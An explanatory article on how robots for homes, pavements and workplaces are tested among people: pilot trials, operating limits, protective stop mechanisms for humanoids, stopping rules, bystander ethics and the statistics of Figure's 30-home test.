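# Pilot trials, staged rollout and post-deployment monitoring for robots in human environments

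## Why robots are tested among people

Makers of robots for homes, workplaces, pavements and roads test them in laboratories and simulators, and then among people. Testing among people includes small supervised trials, staged releases to wider use, and continued monitoring of robots already in service. The public record of this testing is most complete for robotaxis (driverless cars that carry paying passengers) and least complete for household robots and humanoids (robots shaped roughly like a person).

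Laboratory tests are not enough for a household task such as carrying a mug of hot tea from the kitchen to the sofa, past a three-year-old. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* describes demonstration videos of parts of this task, in which NEO, a home humanoid from the company 1X, takes a mug from a person and carries it to the kitchen. To test the whole task in a laboratory, engineers would put a mug on a counter, mark a route, stand a child-sized dummy beside it and count spills, drops and collisions over hundreds of runs. They would learn a good deal, including whether the gripper holds a wet handle and how far the tea sloshes when the robot brakes.

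But the dummy does not run, tug the robot's arm or try to ride on its base. The test also leaves out the parent who fills the mug to the brim, the toy left on a route that was clear a minute ago, and the visitor who steps back in surprise. People change their behavior as they get used to a machine. A family may stay close to the robot for the first two days but leave the child alone in the room with it after two months, and no laboratory session runs long enough to show that change.

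Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, imagine a similar task in a care home, where a robot hands coffee to a frail resident. They calculate that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day makes 100 mistakes a day. In a laboratory, most of those mistakes only spill liquid on the floor, but in a home the outcome depends on who is underneath.

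### Learned policies and the fenced robot

*Embodied AI* means an AI system that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot or a driverless car. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for systems whose learned software works in a closed loop, in which the machine senses, acts, and then senses the changed surroundings. An arm that repeats a programmed path is a robot but not embodied AI. Many companies prefer the phrase "physical AI". The field has not yet agreed on a definition of that phrase, according to *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team of Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026).

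For testing, the most important part of a robot is its *learned policy*, the trained model that turns what the robot senses into movements. The model described in a vendor's press release, *Robot.com Launches R-noid* (2026), takes in a written instruction and a view of the scene and produces the arm and hand movements for the task. Behaviour such as holding a mug lower when a child is near comes from the training examples, if it comes at all, rather than from a written rule, so a tester has to try the robot to find out what it does. Delivery robots are now moving from hand-coded rules to learned policies. Reuters' *Serve Robotics lance un modèle d'IA pour des robots plus rapides* reports that Serve Robotics, whose small wheeled robots carry meals along American pavements, used hand-coded navigation until it introduced a learned model in December 2026.

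Older robots posed an easier problem. Around five million industrial robots are in use, according to Rachman and colleagues, and most do a single repetitive job such as spraying car bodies. They typically work behind cages. The part arrives in the same place each time, the arm follows the same path, and nobody stands within reach while it moves. An assessor can make a long but finite list of what might break, work out what would follow, and set a required reliability for each safeguard.

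When engineers began to remove the cages around robots, they added limits on the force, pressure and energy with which a robot may touch a person. Feng and colleagues trace that shift through the industry's standards. These limits address crushing and bruising, but a robot arm can stay well within all of them and still pour a hot drink over a child. Freezing the robot on contact would not stop liquid that has already left the cup either. This limitation applies to the SeeLight S1, a wheeled home robot from the Chinese firm GigaAI, whose sensors are supposed to freeze its movements the instant it touches a child or a pet, according to Fast Company's *China is deploying the first home cleaning humanoid robot butlers*.

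Some humanoid trials also take place behind barriers. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that BMW added barriers and partitions for its ten-month pilot of the Figure 02 humanoid in South Carolina, in which the robot ran for about 1,250 hours and handled more than 90,000 metal parts. The pilot provides some evidence about grip and endurance, but very little about how the robot would behave around children.

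### Three properties that make field evidence necessary

**Settings vary too much to test them all.** Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) gives examples from a flat: the cat sleeps on the keyboard, a sock has slipped under the sofa, and the owner moved the cups to another cupboard last night. Testers might pick ten features of the tea-carrying task, such as how full the mug is, the floor, the light and where the child stands. If each feature had five possible values, there would be 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. At one run a minute, day and night, testing them all would take more than 18 years.

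Testers don't need to run every combination of conditions. A policy that copes with a dim room and with a full mug will often cope with both at once, and a simulator can run far more variants than a physical robot can. Features that nobody thought to list are a harder problem, because a simulator contains only what its builders included. It also imitates physics imperfectly. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes the persistent difficulty of getting models trained purely in simulation to act as intended in the real world, which researchers call the "reality gap".

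Trials in real homes quickly reveal robots' limits. Figure, the maker of BMW's humanoid, tested its robots on tidying, towel-folding and bed-making in 30 homes where they had received no training. Figure reports that they completed 56% of the trials, compared with 9% for a model trained without the company's dataset of human behaviour. This is real progress, but 44% of the trials were still unfinished. The completion rate also doesn't measure safety, because some failures, such as a badly folded towel, are harmless.

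**Physical harm often cannot be undone.** A company can fix a faulty app after users complain. The co-founder of the Swiss robot maker Embodied AI (2026) points out that a person can usually reject a chatbot's wrong answer before acting on it, whereas a robot's wrong movement has already happened. In CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*, Berkeley robotics professor Ken Goldberg says of a humanoid that "you wouldn't want this thing anywhere near a child or a baby," because humanoids are heavy, fall over, and may thrash about while getting up and hit someone nearby.

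Makers cannot wait until the laboratory work is complete before testing robots among people, because that work is never complete, as the arithmetic shows. Some child will be the first to meet the robot whatever its makers do, but they can decide how many people meet it at first, how heavy it is, how fast it moves and who stands by to stop it. The risk of irreversible harm is a reason to run small trials early rather than learn the same lessons from ten thousand customers.

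**Software updates change the robot after sale.** 1X said that NEO would gain abilities with every update, according to The Robot Report. A test result therefore applies to one version of the software, and a customer's robot may be running a different version months later. A single change can be large. Serve says its new model cut human interventions by a third and raised speed in crowded places by more than 50%. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so a robot that hits someone at one and a half times its old speed carries 2.25 times the energy. Serve's figure may only mean that its robots stop less often, in which case collisions would not necessarily be harder than before. Someone has to test the robots on pavements among people to find out which is true.

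### The kinds of harm in question

Perlo and colleagues sort the risks of embodied AI into four groups. *Physical* risks include accidents and deliberate harm, such as when an attacker manipulates the model into bypassing its safeguards. *Informational* risks are invasions of privacy and false information. *Economic* risks are lost jobs, wider inequality and the concentration of power. *Social* risks include discrimination, unclear liability, decisions nobody can explain, and unhealthy attachments to machines.

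A trial can reveal only some of these harms. A small trial will reveal spills, falls and near-collisions if they are frequent enough, along with some privacy problems. Goldberg notes that a cleaning robot's cameras could capture the receipts and bills in a customer's home. A trial of a hundred homes will not reveal job losses, because they depend on scale. Trials are also poorly suited to revealing deliberate attacks, since an attacker may well wait until there are more robots to attack. Some harms do not fit neatly into these categories. HuffPost Greece's *Διανομή φαγητού με... ρομπότ στο Λος Άντζελες* reports complaints from people in Los Angeles that delivery robots make pavements harder to pass, especially in a wheelchair. This can happen without a collision, and a test track has no residents to report it.

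### Which robots are in public use at the end of 2026

Robotaxis and pavement delivery robots are in ordinary public use, while humanoids that do housework are still mostly in trials or on order. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, serves 15 markets and earlier in the year reported more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*; Motional, Tesla and Zoox are also expanding. Serve has more than 2,000 robots, its rival Coco makes about 1,000 deliveries a day in Los Angeles, and the Russian company Yandex had passed 1,000 delivery rovers by the second quarter, as CNews' *«Яндекс» до конца года начнет доставку роботами-гуманоидами* (2026) reports. Serve also gained a hospital robot when it bought Diligent Robotics. Workplace humanoids are somewhere between trial and regular use. Agility Robotics claims more than 65,000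 operating hours for its Digit at nine sites, but da Costa writes in *A Humanoid Robot Company Just Hit Wall Street* that the company still has to turn pilots into regular paid work. In homes, the Chinese company PrimeBOT began delivering personal robots to buyers on 1 October, according to Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*, though the 10,000 is the number of robots made, not the number in use. Tau Robotics is running a cleaning pilot open to 1,000 San Francisco households. 1X promised its first American deliveries of NEO for 2026, and SMARTmania's coverage in November suggested that the robot had no owners yet.

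### The working vocabulary

A *pilot trial* is a limited, supervised use of a robot in a real setting, with its questions, limits and stopping rules written down beforehand. Developers often start with their own staff. In November 2026 Yandex was testing robot deliveries to its employees' desks, ahead of a planned pilot in which humanoids would carry orders indoors at four locations. GigaAI planned to put its first 100 units in employees' homes, and 1X runs an internal home-testing programme, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots*. Staff live in real, untidy homes, but they know more about the robot than a customer would. Companies also use "pilot" more loosely, for something closer to an early paid service, such as Tau's, which charges $30 an hour.

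*Operating limits* are the places, tasks, people and conditions for which a robot is approved. For example, NEO's maker blocks cooking at first. Engineers working on driverless cars call these limits the operational design domain. Setting them requires knowing something about where the robot starts to fail, and developers may know little about this. Tau's chief executive said of his company's cleaning robot that "we are not entirely sure ourselves where the limits are".

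In a *staged rollout*, a developer expands a robot's use in steps, each of which depends on evidence from the one before. CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* reports that Serve tried its robots at one South Side restaurant over the summer and then extended the service to 35 restaurants there. This counts as a staged rollout only if the summer's results could have stopped the expansion.

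*Teleoperation*, in which a distant person directly controls the robot's movements, is easily confused with *remote assistance*, in which the person gives information or advice while the robot keeps control of its movements. For example, a remote assistant might tell a stopped robotaxi that the lane ahead is closed, and the car then plans its own way round. When a journalist tried NEO, an operator in a virtual-reality headset steered it throughout. The robot took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. A session like that provides evidence about the hardware and the operator, but hardly any about the learned policy.

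*Exposure* is the amount of use in which harm could have occurred, counted in hours, miles, tasks or encounters. According to company figures in El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is roughly 180 injury crashes, a count that can be judged only against the miles driven. For a robot that carries tea, trips past a child would be a better unit than miles.

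*Post-deployment monitoring* means continuing to collect and review evidence about robots already in use. Waymo's quarterly safety figures come from such monitoring. Among other things, it should catch *emergent failures*, which pre-release testing missed and which appear in real use, often because of how the robot, people and setting interact. In March 2026 a Serve robot crashed into a Chicago bus shelter, although the company says its robots could already detect inanimate objects. The crash was an emergent failure if Serve's testing had not revealed the problem beforehand.

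### From pilot to correction and back

These pieces form a loop, as the tea-carrying robot illustrates. The developer begins with a pilot trial in twenty employees' homes, with lidded mugs, no small children and a supervisor who can stop the robot. The trial ends with a *stage gate*, a decision point with criteria that the robot must meet before its use widens. The criteria might be no spills near a person and fewer than a set number of interventions (when a person stops, corrects or takes over the robot) per hundred trips. If the robot passes, the developer admits more homes, including some with children. Monitoring then shows that the robot tips the mug when it steers round a stair gate, which none of the twenty homes had. The developer bars the robot from carrying drinks in homes with stair gates, retrains the policy, and takes the new version back to a small trial, because the retraining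 may have changed other behaviour too.

Companies already have some of the tools for this. Korosec reports in *Serve Robotics launches new business to become the AWS for robots* that Serve is selling other robot makers a tool that finds unusual cases in the data their robots collect, so that they can use those cases in further training.

A regulator's intervention can also send a deployed robot back to an earlier stage of testing. On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo cars entered a construction zone on a California freeway. Сега's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's robotaxis from California freeways after that and a second incident the next day. Waymo suspended commercial freeway rides in every market that had them and continued freeway testing with trained specialists at the wheel, which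 returned that part of its service to the pilot stage. The department's spokesman said that similar incidents had already happened on 18 May, so any changes Waymo made between May and November did not keep its cars out of construction zones.

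## How a controlled pilot is set up and run

A pilot trial starts with a question specific enough that the answer could be "no". The maker of a tidying robot might ask whether it can clear the living-room floor in homes it has never been in, without hurting anyone, while needing a person's help in fewer than one session in ten. Unlike "Does the robot work in homes?", which is too vague, this question specifies the place, the task and the pass mark, so the team knows what to record and will find it harder to change the target afterwards.

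A robot can perform well in a demonstration and still not be ready for such a trial. *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt et al., 2026) summarises a panel of engineers who wanted developers to treat readiness for deployment as a separate milestone from a working prototype, because lighting, maintenance and users' habits expose weaknesses that nobody noticed during development. BMW Group takes its humanoid suppliers through a desk assessment, laboratory tests on tasks from its own production and a short test deployment in a plant before starting a pilot. Hexagon's wheeled humanoid, AEON, passed its laboratory tests and had its first test deployment in Leipzig in December 2025. BMW planned a second test deployment from April 2026 and the pilot for that summer.

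### The 2026 checklist for public deployments

Researchers who take robots into museums, stations and streets mostly learn the practical side by word of mouth. Journals seldom publish accounts of what went wrong, so laboratories repeat one another's mistakes. Liang, Babel and colleagues (2026) tried to write this knowledge down in *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public*. They had 42 years of deployments between them, in North America and Europe, and each listed the steps they had taken or wished they had taken. They merged the lists and sorted them into a grid of three phases and three domains. They then interviewed six other researchers for an hour each, and these researchers mostly suggested additions. The resulting checklist has 48 topics, each on a card with detailed items on the back. A team can pick cards on a website and export its own list.

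| | Robot | People | Site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Match robot and site; test in the laboratory, then on site; plan transport and charging | Plan consent, payment and data protection; train the team and prepare it for the strain of fieldwork | Get the site authorities' approval; keep emergency exits clear; tell the public |
| During | Schedule someone to stand by; maintain and recheck the robot; log every change | Answer questions; move privacy signs that people miss; check that the recording works | Stay in touch with guards and cleaners; recheck access as obstacles move |
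| After | Remove the equipment; check the robot's condition; deal with the data it holds | Pay people who helped; write down first impressions; blur faces in videos | Clean up; thank the hosts; report the results to the public |

Sydney Thompson, a co-author, used the checklist for a deployment in a university rotunda in 2025. It prompted Thompson to write troubleshooting guides so the robot's handlers could fix simple faults without help. It also reminded the handlers to note unusual behaviour. On a rainy day they recorded that people were sheltering in the rotunda instead of walking through it, which mattered for anyone using the data later. Even with the checklist, more people came than expected, the robot moved more than it had in tests, and one of its motors overheated after several hours.

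The evidence for the checklist is so far limited to six favourable interviews and the authors' own use, with no comparison between teams that had it and teams that did not. It also comes from university studies, in which researchers usually stay near the robot. A company can use the same topics as prompts for a delivery robot or a home robot, but it still has to set its own thresholds for passing and stopping.

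### From a list of hazards to operating limits

Before anyone visits a site, the team does a hazard analysis. It lists the ways the robot could hurt someone, with the cause, severity and likelihood of each, and a measure to reduce the risk. Someone then has to decide whether the risk that remains, called the *residual risk*, is low enough. A tidying robot might trip a grandmother who steps backwards, close its gripper on a child's fingers, or put a packet of tablets in the toy box, where a toddler finds it hours later. Limits on speed and force would not prevent the last of these harms, because it happens after the robot has stopped moving.

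Li and colleagues describe a panel whose safety engineers wanted to keep hazard analysis for learned systems but extend it to cover gaps in the training data and performance that drifts over time. In a hazard analysis of a learned policy, the cause is the hard part to fill in, but the team can find out which household objects were missing from the training examples and deliberately test the robot with them.

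In the laboratory rehearsal, the team builds a mock living room and runs the robot through ordinary sessions. The engineers then deliberately cause faults by disconnecting the network, dimming the lights, covering a camera, and pressing the stop button while the arm is holding a full glass. The rehearsal should use the exact hardware and software of the trial. Li and colleagues give the example of a model that trains on high-definition simulated images and then fails because the real camera has a lower resolution. The attendants rehearse too, since most of them will never have had to stop a robot quickly.

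The team then visits the site. Liang and colleagues advise going at the time of day when the trial will run, since a station at night is a poor guide to the same station in the daytime. The team should test the Wi-Fi in several places, find power sockets, and look for stairs, gutters and tactile paving that the robot can't cross. One expert whom Liang and colleagues interviewed visits the site before choosing a robot. A company testing its own product can't choose a different robot to suit the site, so it mostly uses visits to rule places out. For a tidying robot, the most useful time to visit is probably six in the evening, when the children are home and dinner is cooking.

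The team can now write the operating limits. For the first trial of the tidying robot, the limits might be one floor, no stairs, objects under a kilogram, no glass or medicines, and no children under six in the room. The robot can enforce the weight limit with a sensor, but keeping young children out depends on a parent remembering to shut a door. The team should expect that limit to fail sometimes and choose the other protections accordingly.

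### Protective layers, and how to stop a robot that balances

A robot inside its operating limits will still make mistakes, so a pilot uses several protections against injury. Speed and force limits make contact less harmful. A fence, floor markings or sensors can define an exclusion zone, which nobody may enter while the robot moves. An attendant watches and intervenes, but may need a second and a half to notice a problem and press a stop button. In that time, a robot moving at half a metre a second travels 75 centimetres. The stop control should act through a separate safety circuit, because the learned policy may be what has gone wrong. It can be a button or a hand-held pendant like the one described in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026).

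If four such layers each failed once in a hundred times, all four would fail together once in 100 million, but only if their failures were independent. In practice they share causes of failure. For example, one lost wireless connection can disable both a remote stop button and the video a distant supervisor needs to notice the danger.

Stopping can be dangerous too. Liang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which robots halted abruptly and startled passers-by into dodging them. The problem is worse for a two-legged robot, which stays upright only because its motors keep making small corrections, so cutting the power may make it fall. A wheeled robot generally stays where it is when it loses power, provided its brakes hold and its arm does not drop.

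A simple model of the fall treats the robot as an inverted pendulum, a weight on top of a stick, with its centre of mass at height *h*. A small initial lean θ₀ grows as θ(t) = θ₀ cosh(t/τ), where τ = √(h/g) and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For *h* = 0.9 metres, τ is about 0.3 seconds. A robot that starts with a one-degree lean reaches thirty degrees in about 1.2 seconds, which leaves a bystander little time to move. Agility Robotics' newest humanoid, Digit 5, weighs 129 kilograms, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. If its centre of mass dropped 0.8 metres, the fall would release about 1,000 joules, equal to the robot's kinetic energy when moving at 14 kilometres an hour. These figures are rough because a real robot's knees would fold.

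Engineers therefore use a *category 1 stop*. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* explains that this keeps the motors powered while the machine slows down, then cuts the power. When someone presses Digit's emergency stop, the power stays on until the robot can stop without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*.

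Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the company arrived at this arrangement. The third generation of Digit at first had only a remote emergency stop. The company added a safety controller outside the robot, but this created a new hazard because Digit would fall if it lost communication with the controller. Engineers then put a safety controller on board, added the category 1 stop, and gave customers' staff a control pendant. Agility still did not consider this enough to protect people nearby, and kept all its deployed humanoids behind barriers. Even a controlled stop may not keep the robot from falling if a knee motor fails or the balancing software has a fault.

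*Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work* (Agility Robotics, 2026) announced a robot for use without the barriers. The company says Digit 5 monitors for people and responds by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position" (quoted in Tangermann, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, 2026). In Agility's promotional video, it drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Tangermann's headline jokingly calls this "fear", but the engineering reason is that a robot that is already low has much less far to fall. According to techAU, a separate safety controller triggers the response if someone gets too close.

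Agility calls its goal *cooperative safety*, meaning that robots and people share a space without barriers but stay a safe distance apart. Tech Briefs reports that Melonie Wise, then at Agility, distinguished this from collaborative safety, where a person and a robot may handle the same object. Helping someone out of a chair would need collaborative safety. So far the public evidence for Digit 5 is the company's description and a video, which don't show how often the robot fails to detect a person. Early access should begin in the first half of 2027. ITPro's *Can robots work safely alongside humans?* quotes Agility's Peggy Johnson, interviewed about the earlier Digit, as saying that no humanoid was certified to work outside a protected area.

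The kneeling response also needs room. If the robot takes half a second to detect a person and two seconds to kneel, a person walking towards it at 1.6 metres a second covers four metres before it finishes. Adding the robot's height of 1.8 metres, in case it topples while kneeling, means it must detect the person from 5.8 metres away. This is possible in a straight warehouse aisle but not at a blind corner. Koetsier reports that Agility is working with FORT Robotics on systems that give the robot information from beyond its own sensors, which could help with corners in a factory. Few places in a flat allow 5.8 metres between a person and the robot, so even a successful warehouse trial of this design would provide little evidence about how it would perform in homes.

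### What BMW learned in ten months

In BMW's 2025 pilot in South Carolina, Figure 02 worked behind barriers, lifting sheet-metal parts and positioning them for welding. BMW Group reports roughly 1,250 operating hours and 90,000 parts, around 1.2 million steps, and more than 30,000 cars that the robot helped to build. It also reports ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday over ten months, but 1,250 hours would fill only 125 such shifts, or 25 working weeks. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* gives a total of eleven months, with six months of daily running, which fits the hours better.

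Figure set three targets that are good examples of pilot criteria. Each cycle had to take no more than 84 seconds, including no more than 37 for loading. All three parts had to be in the right place in more than 99% of cycles in a shift, and there were to be no interventions. Neither company's account gives the results against these targets, including the number of interventions, so outsiders can't tell whether the robot met them. The published totals work out at about 30,000 cycles, or one every 150 seconds on average. That is slower than the 84-second target, but the line may have been stopped for part of that time.

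The robot's forearm failed more often than any other hardware in the trial, so Figure removed a circuit board and moving cables from the wrist of the next model. Movements that the robot had learned in the laboratory transferred to shift work faster than BMW expected. BMW also found that it had to involve its IT, occupational safety, production and logistics staff early. It had chosen the body shop because it was already highly automated and its workers were used to new machines. This was a sensible place to start, but the workers' acceptance of the robot may not carry over to a hospital or a supermarket. BMW Group is continuing with the successor, Figure 03, which has soft components intended to make it safer.

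BMW's conclusion that humanoids can do precise, repetitive work safely is fair for work behind barriers, but the trial provides almost no evidence about shared space. If people stay outside the barriers while the robot moves, it encounters almost no one, however many hours it runs. The trial cannot show whether the robot would detect a worker crouching behind a rack, or whether workers would reach across to straighten a part or stop noticing a warning sound after a month. The 65,000 hours that Agility claims for Digit have the same limitation. When either company removes its barriers, it will have to start collecting evidence about encounters almost from scratch.

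### A protocol for a tidying robot in 100 homes

Suppose a company has a wheeled, one-armed tidying robot that weighs 45 kilograms, moves at no more than 0.3 metres a second and stays upright when its power goes off. The company plans three one-hour sessions a week in each of 100 homes for eight weeks, for a total of 2,400 sessions.

Before the robot enters the trial, it must complete 300 hours in mock homes without a contact that could have injured someone, and its stop button must work in all 200 tests, some with the arm loaded. The company freezes the software for the eight-week trial. If it must fix a safety fault, the new version goes through the pre-trial tests again. A home qualifies if the living area is on one level, a person has room to get past the robot, and no child under six lives there. Within those limits, the company should recruit as varied a group of households as it can.

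Every adult in the home consents separately, since the person who volunteered may be the only one who wants the robot. The consent form states what the cameras record, who may watch remotely, how long the company keeps the video, and that anyone can withdraw without losing the payment. Older children also get an explanation and can refuse. If the company recruits its own employees, as robot makers often do, someone outside their management chain should ask them, because it is hard to say no to a boss.

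An attendant comes to every session for the first two weeks, a total of 600 visits. After that, an adult in the household keeps the stop control within reach, and a remote supervisor watches the session and can stop the robot but does not steer it. If teleoperation is needed to free a stuck robot, the session is marked in the log so that nobody later counts the operator's skill as the robot's.

The log for each session records the software version, the running time, the number of people in the room, the tasks the robot finished, and every intervention with its reason. It also records every *near miss*, an event that could have caused harm but did not. The robot saves video from the half-minute before and after each near miss and deletes the rest within a week. Liang and colleagues warn that teams often lose sessions because somebody forgot to start recording or a battery ran out, so this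 robot won't start unless the log is running.

The company writes three stopping rules before the first visit:

- Any injury that needs first aid stops all 100 robots the same day, including an injury from something the robot put in the wrong place. They restart only when an outside reviewer accepts the explanation and the remedy.
- Two near misses of the same kind, in any two homes, stop that task everywhere. If the gripper twice closes on an object that a person is holding, no robot picks anything up until the engineers have found the cause and repeated the rehearsal.
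- A robot that loses a protective layer stops at once. This covers a failed daily test of the stop button, a lost connection to the supervisor and an attendant who does not turn up. If the same technical fault appears in a second home, every robot stops.

The person who applies the rules should have no stake in the launch date. A team that has spent two years on a robot will be tempted to call the second near miss a coincidence. Sometimes the team will be right, but a false alarm causes only a few days' delay. A bigger worry is that strict rules give attendants a reason not to report near misses, so someone outside the project should check a sample of the saved video, and a sample of the ordinary footage before the robot deletes it.

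At the closing review, the team compares the results with the original question. It includes the households that dropped out, because they may have had the worst experience. Even 2,400 sessions without an injury would not rule out rare harms. The team may then widen the trial, repeat it with changes or tighter limits, or end the project, and it tells the participants its decision.

### Bystanders who never agreed

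Consent forms do not cover *bystanders*, people near the robot who neither bought it nor agreed to take part in its trial, such as pedestrians or visiting neighbours. Critics object that public trials are experiments on these people, because the developer exposes them to a risk it does not yet understand in order to learn about that risk. In medicine, this would require each person's informed consent, and the ethics are not obviously different when the subject is a passer-by.

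In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel argues that introducing a new technology is a social experiment, whether or not anyone calls it that, because nobody can reliably predict its effects. He then asks when such an experiment is acceptable. In his view, requiring individual consent works poorly where the risks fall on a whole community, because one person's refusal would block everyone else. He instead proposes sixteen conditions drawn from the principles of medical research ethics.

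Van de Poel's conditions require that there be no other reasonable way to gain the knowledge, and that the experimenters contain and monitor the risks, scale up deliberately, and be able and willing to stop. In place of individual consent, he asks that people be informed, that a democratically legitimate body approve the experiment, and that those exposed be able to influence and withdraw from it. He also asks for protection of vulnerable people, a fair distribution of hazards and benefits, and compensation for irreversible harm.

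A pavement trial can meet many of these. A city council can approve it, cap the number of robots, demand data and end the permit. The company can keep the robots light and slow and carry insurance. Informing people is harder, because pedestrians see a notice on the robot only once they meet the robot, and a blind pedestrian may never read it. Liang and colleagues advise giving the public a way to contact the team, for example to have a recording deleted.

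A pavement trial fails on withdrawal because some people can't easily avoid the robots. Most people can cross the street, but a wheelchair user needs a dropped kerb to do so, and someone whose only route to the bus stop passes the restaurant meets the robots every day. These people also benefit little, since the meals go to somebody else. The council could let people avoid the robots by keeping them off one side of the street or banning them at certain hours, though this would restrict the service. Without such a measure, the trial goes ahead with the community's approval but without the consent of the people most exposed to it. That may still be acceptable for a small, slow robot. It is much harder to defend if a trial on a closed campus could have answered the same question, because the pavement trial then also fails van de Poel's condition about other means.

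Trials in homes have almost the opposite difficulties. No elected body approves the trial, and a company may have no ethics board like the ones that review university studies. But the household can tell a guest about the robot and switch it off. The 100-home protocol could require the robot to return to its dock and cover its cameras whenever someone who has not consented comes in. This would protect visitors well, but the trial would then produce no evidence about them, and the robot will meet many visitors once it is on sale. A later trial could collect that evidence by signing up grandparents and regular guests in advance.

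Paid cleaners and carers need extra protection, because leaving the room may mean losing an afternoon's wages. The company should ask for their consent privately, before the household signs, and pay them for any visit that the robot cuts short.

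## What the numbers from a trial can and cannot show

A pilot trial measures how often the robot finished its task and how often it hurt someone or came close. A team has to keep these two results separate, because a high success rate is very little evidence of a low injury rate. A failed task is often harmless, while a robot that clears every toy off the floor may have knocked over a toddler in the process.

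Measuring how often a robot seriously injures someone also takes far more data than measuring how often it fails at its tasks. Home robots still fail often enough that a few hundred attempts are enough to estimate the failure rate fairly well. Serious injuries should be rare, so a trial of ordinary size may contain none even if the robot is not safe enough to sell.

### Figure's test in 30 homes

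Figure's test of its Helix 2.5 model, published on 17 September 2026, is one of the best-documented measurements of task success in homes. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) gives the rules for tidying, towel-folding and bed-making. The robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, taking at most a minute per toy. It had three minutes to fold each towel so that the four corners lay within an inch of one another. To make the bed, it had to pull the pillows and both corners of the duvet into the top third of the bed and leave the cover smooth.

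Figure fixed these rules in advance and gave no credit for partly completed tasks. For each task, it used the same version of the model in all 30 homes, and it kept the test toys, towels and bedding out of the task training data. The robot had learned the three tasks elsewhere, so the test measured whether it could do them in unfamiliar homes.

Леви's *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении* reports that the robot completed 237 of 420 trials, or 56%. Figure also trained a second model on the same task data but without Index, its collection of videos of people doing everyday things. Most accounts put that model's success rate at 9%, while Леви puts it at 8.3%. Because the company changed nothing else and evaluated both models blind, the comparison is good evidence that the videos helped.

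A different set of 420 trials would have given a slightly different percentage. A *95% confidence interval* expresses that uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. For a success rate *p* measured over *n* independent trials, the interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n).

With *p* = 0.564 and *n* = 420, the result is 56%, plus or minus 5 points. Chance cannot plausibly explain the gap between 56% and 9%.

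Because the trials give no partial credit, both percentages are lower than the robot's success rate on single objects. Suppose a tidying trial has 14 toys, and the robot has the same, independent chance of collecting each one. A robot that collects each toy 96% of the time clears the whole floor in 56% of trials, because 0.96¹⁴ is about 0.56. At 84% per toy, it clears the floor in only 9% of trials. To reach 90%, it would need to collect each toy more than 99% of the time. Whole-task scoring is still right for a customer, who wants a clear floor, but a sixfold rise in success can come from a modest improvement in grasping.

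The 56% also combines three tasks. A robot that succeeded 85% of the time with toys, 60% with towels and 24% with beds would have about the same average. A success can also be slow. In a Figure video described in 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026), the robot took more than five minutes to fold four towels, which was well within the time limit.

The test provides hardly any evidence about safety. Figure counted a trial as a failure if a person had to intervene for safety reasons. That rule is sensible for measuring success, but it puts a dangerous movement in the same category as a crumpled duvet. Infobae and Леви don't report how many of the 183 failures involved a safety intervention. Even if none did, an attendant might have missed a dangerous movement in a trial that was counted as a success.

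Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that these are company figures without independent peer review. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports that others in the industry deny that the model generalises at all. If Figure applied its rules as described, the results support some generalisation, because the robot finished tasks in homes where nobody had trained it. They don't show that it could wipe a mirror or load a dishwasher in those homes. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, advises against assuming that robots can transfer a skill to a new setting unless someone has explicitly shown it. Figure itself says it has not solved general humanoid robotics, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*.

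Figure also reported that it could predict how a training measure would improve with more data. It trained four models on increasing amounts of Index, up to eight times the smallest amount, and forecast the largest model's error at predicting the next recorded action. The forecast missed by 0.54% of the total variation. But nobody has shown how many more beds a robot would make, or how many fewer people it would bump into, for a given drop in that error.

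### Repeated trials in the same home

The interval of 52% to 61% is too narrow because the 420 trials were not independent. They took place in 30 homes, an average of 14 trials per home. If the gap beside a bed is too tight for the robot, the robot will probably fail there every time, and repeating the trial in that home adds little information.

Statisticians describe this similarity with a correlation *r*, which is 0 if trials in the same home are no more alike than trials in different homes and 1 if they always turn out the same way. Let each trial have variance σ². The sum of *m* trials in one home has variance mσ² from the trials themselves, plus m(m − 1)rσ² from the pairs that vary together. That is 1 + (m − 1)r times the variance of *m* independent trials. So *n* trials carry only as much information as

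n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. For Figure's test, with *n* = 420 and *m* = 14, the results depend heavily on *r*:

| Correlation within a home | Equivalent independent trials | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 420 | 52% to 61% |
| 0.1 | 183 | 49% to 64% |
| 0.3 | 86 | 46% to 67% |
| 1 | 30 | 39% to 74% |

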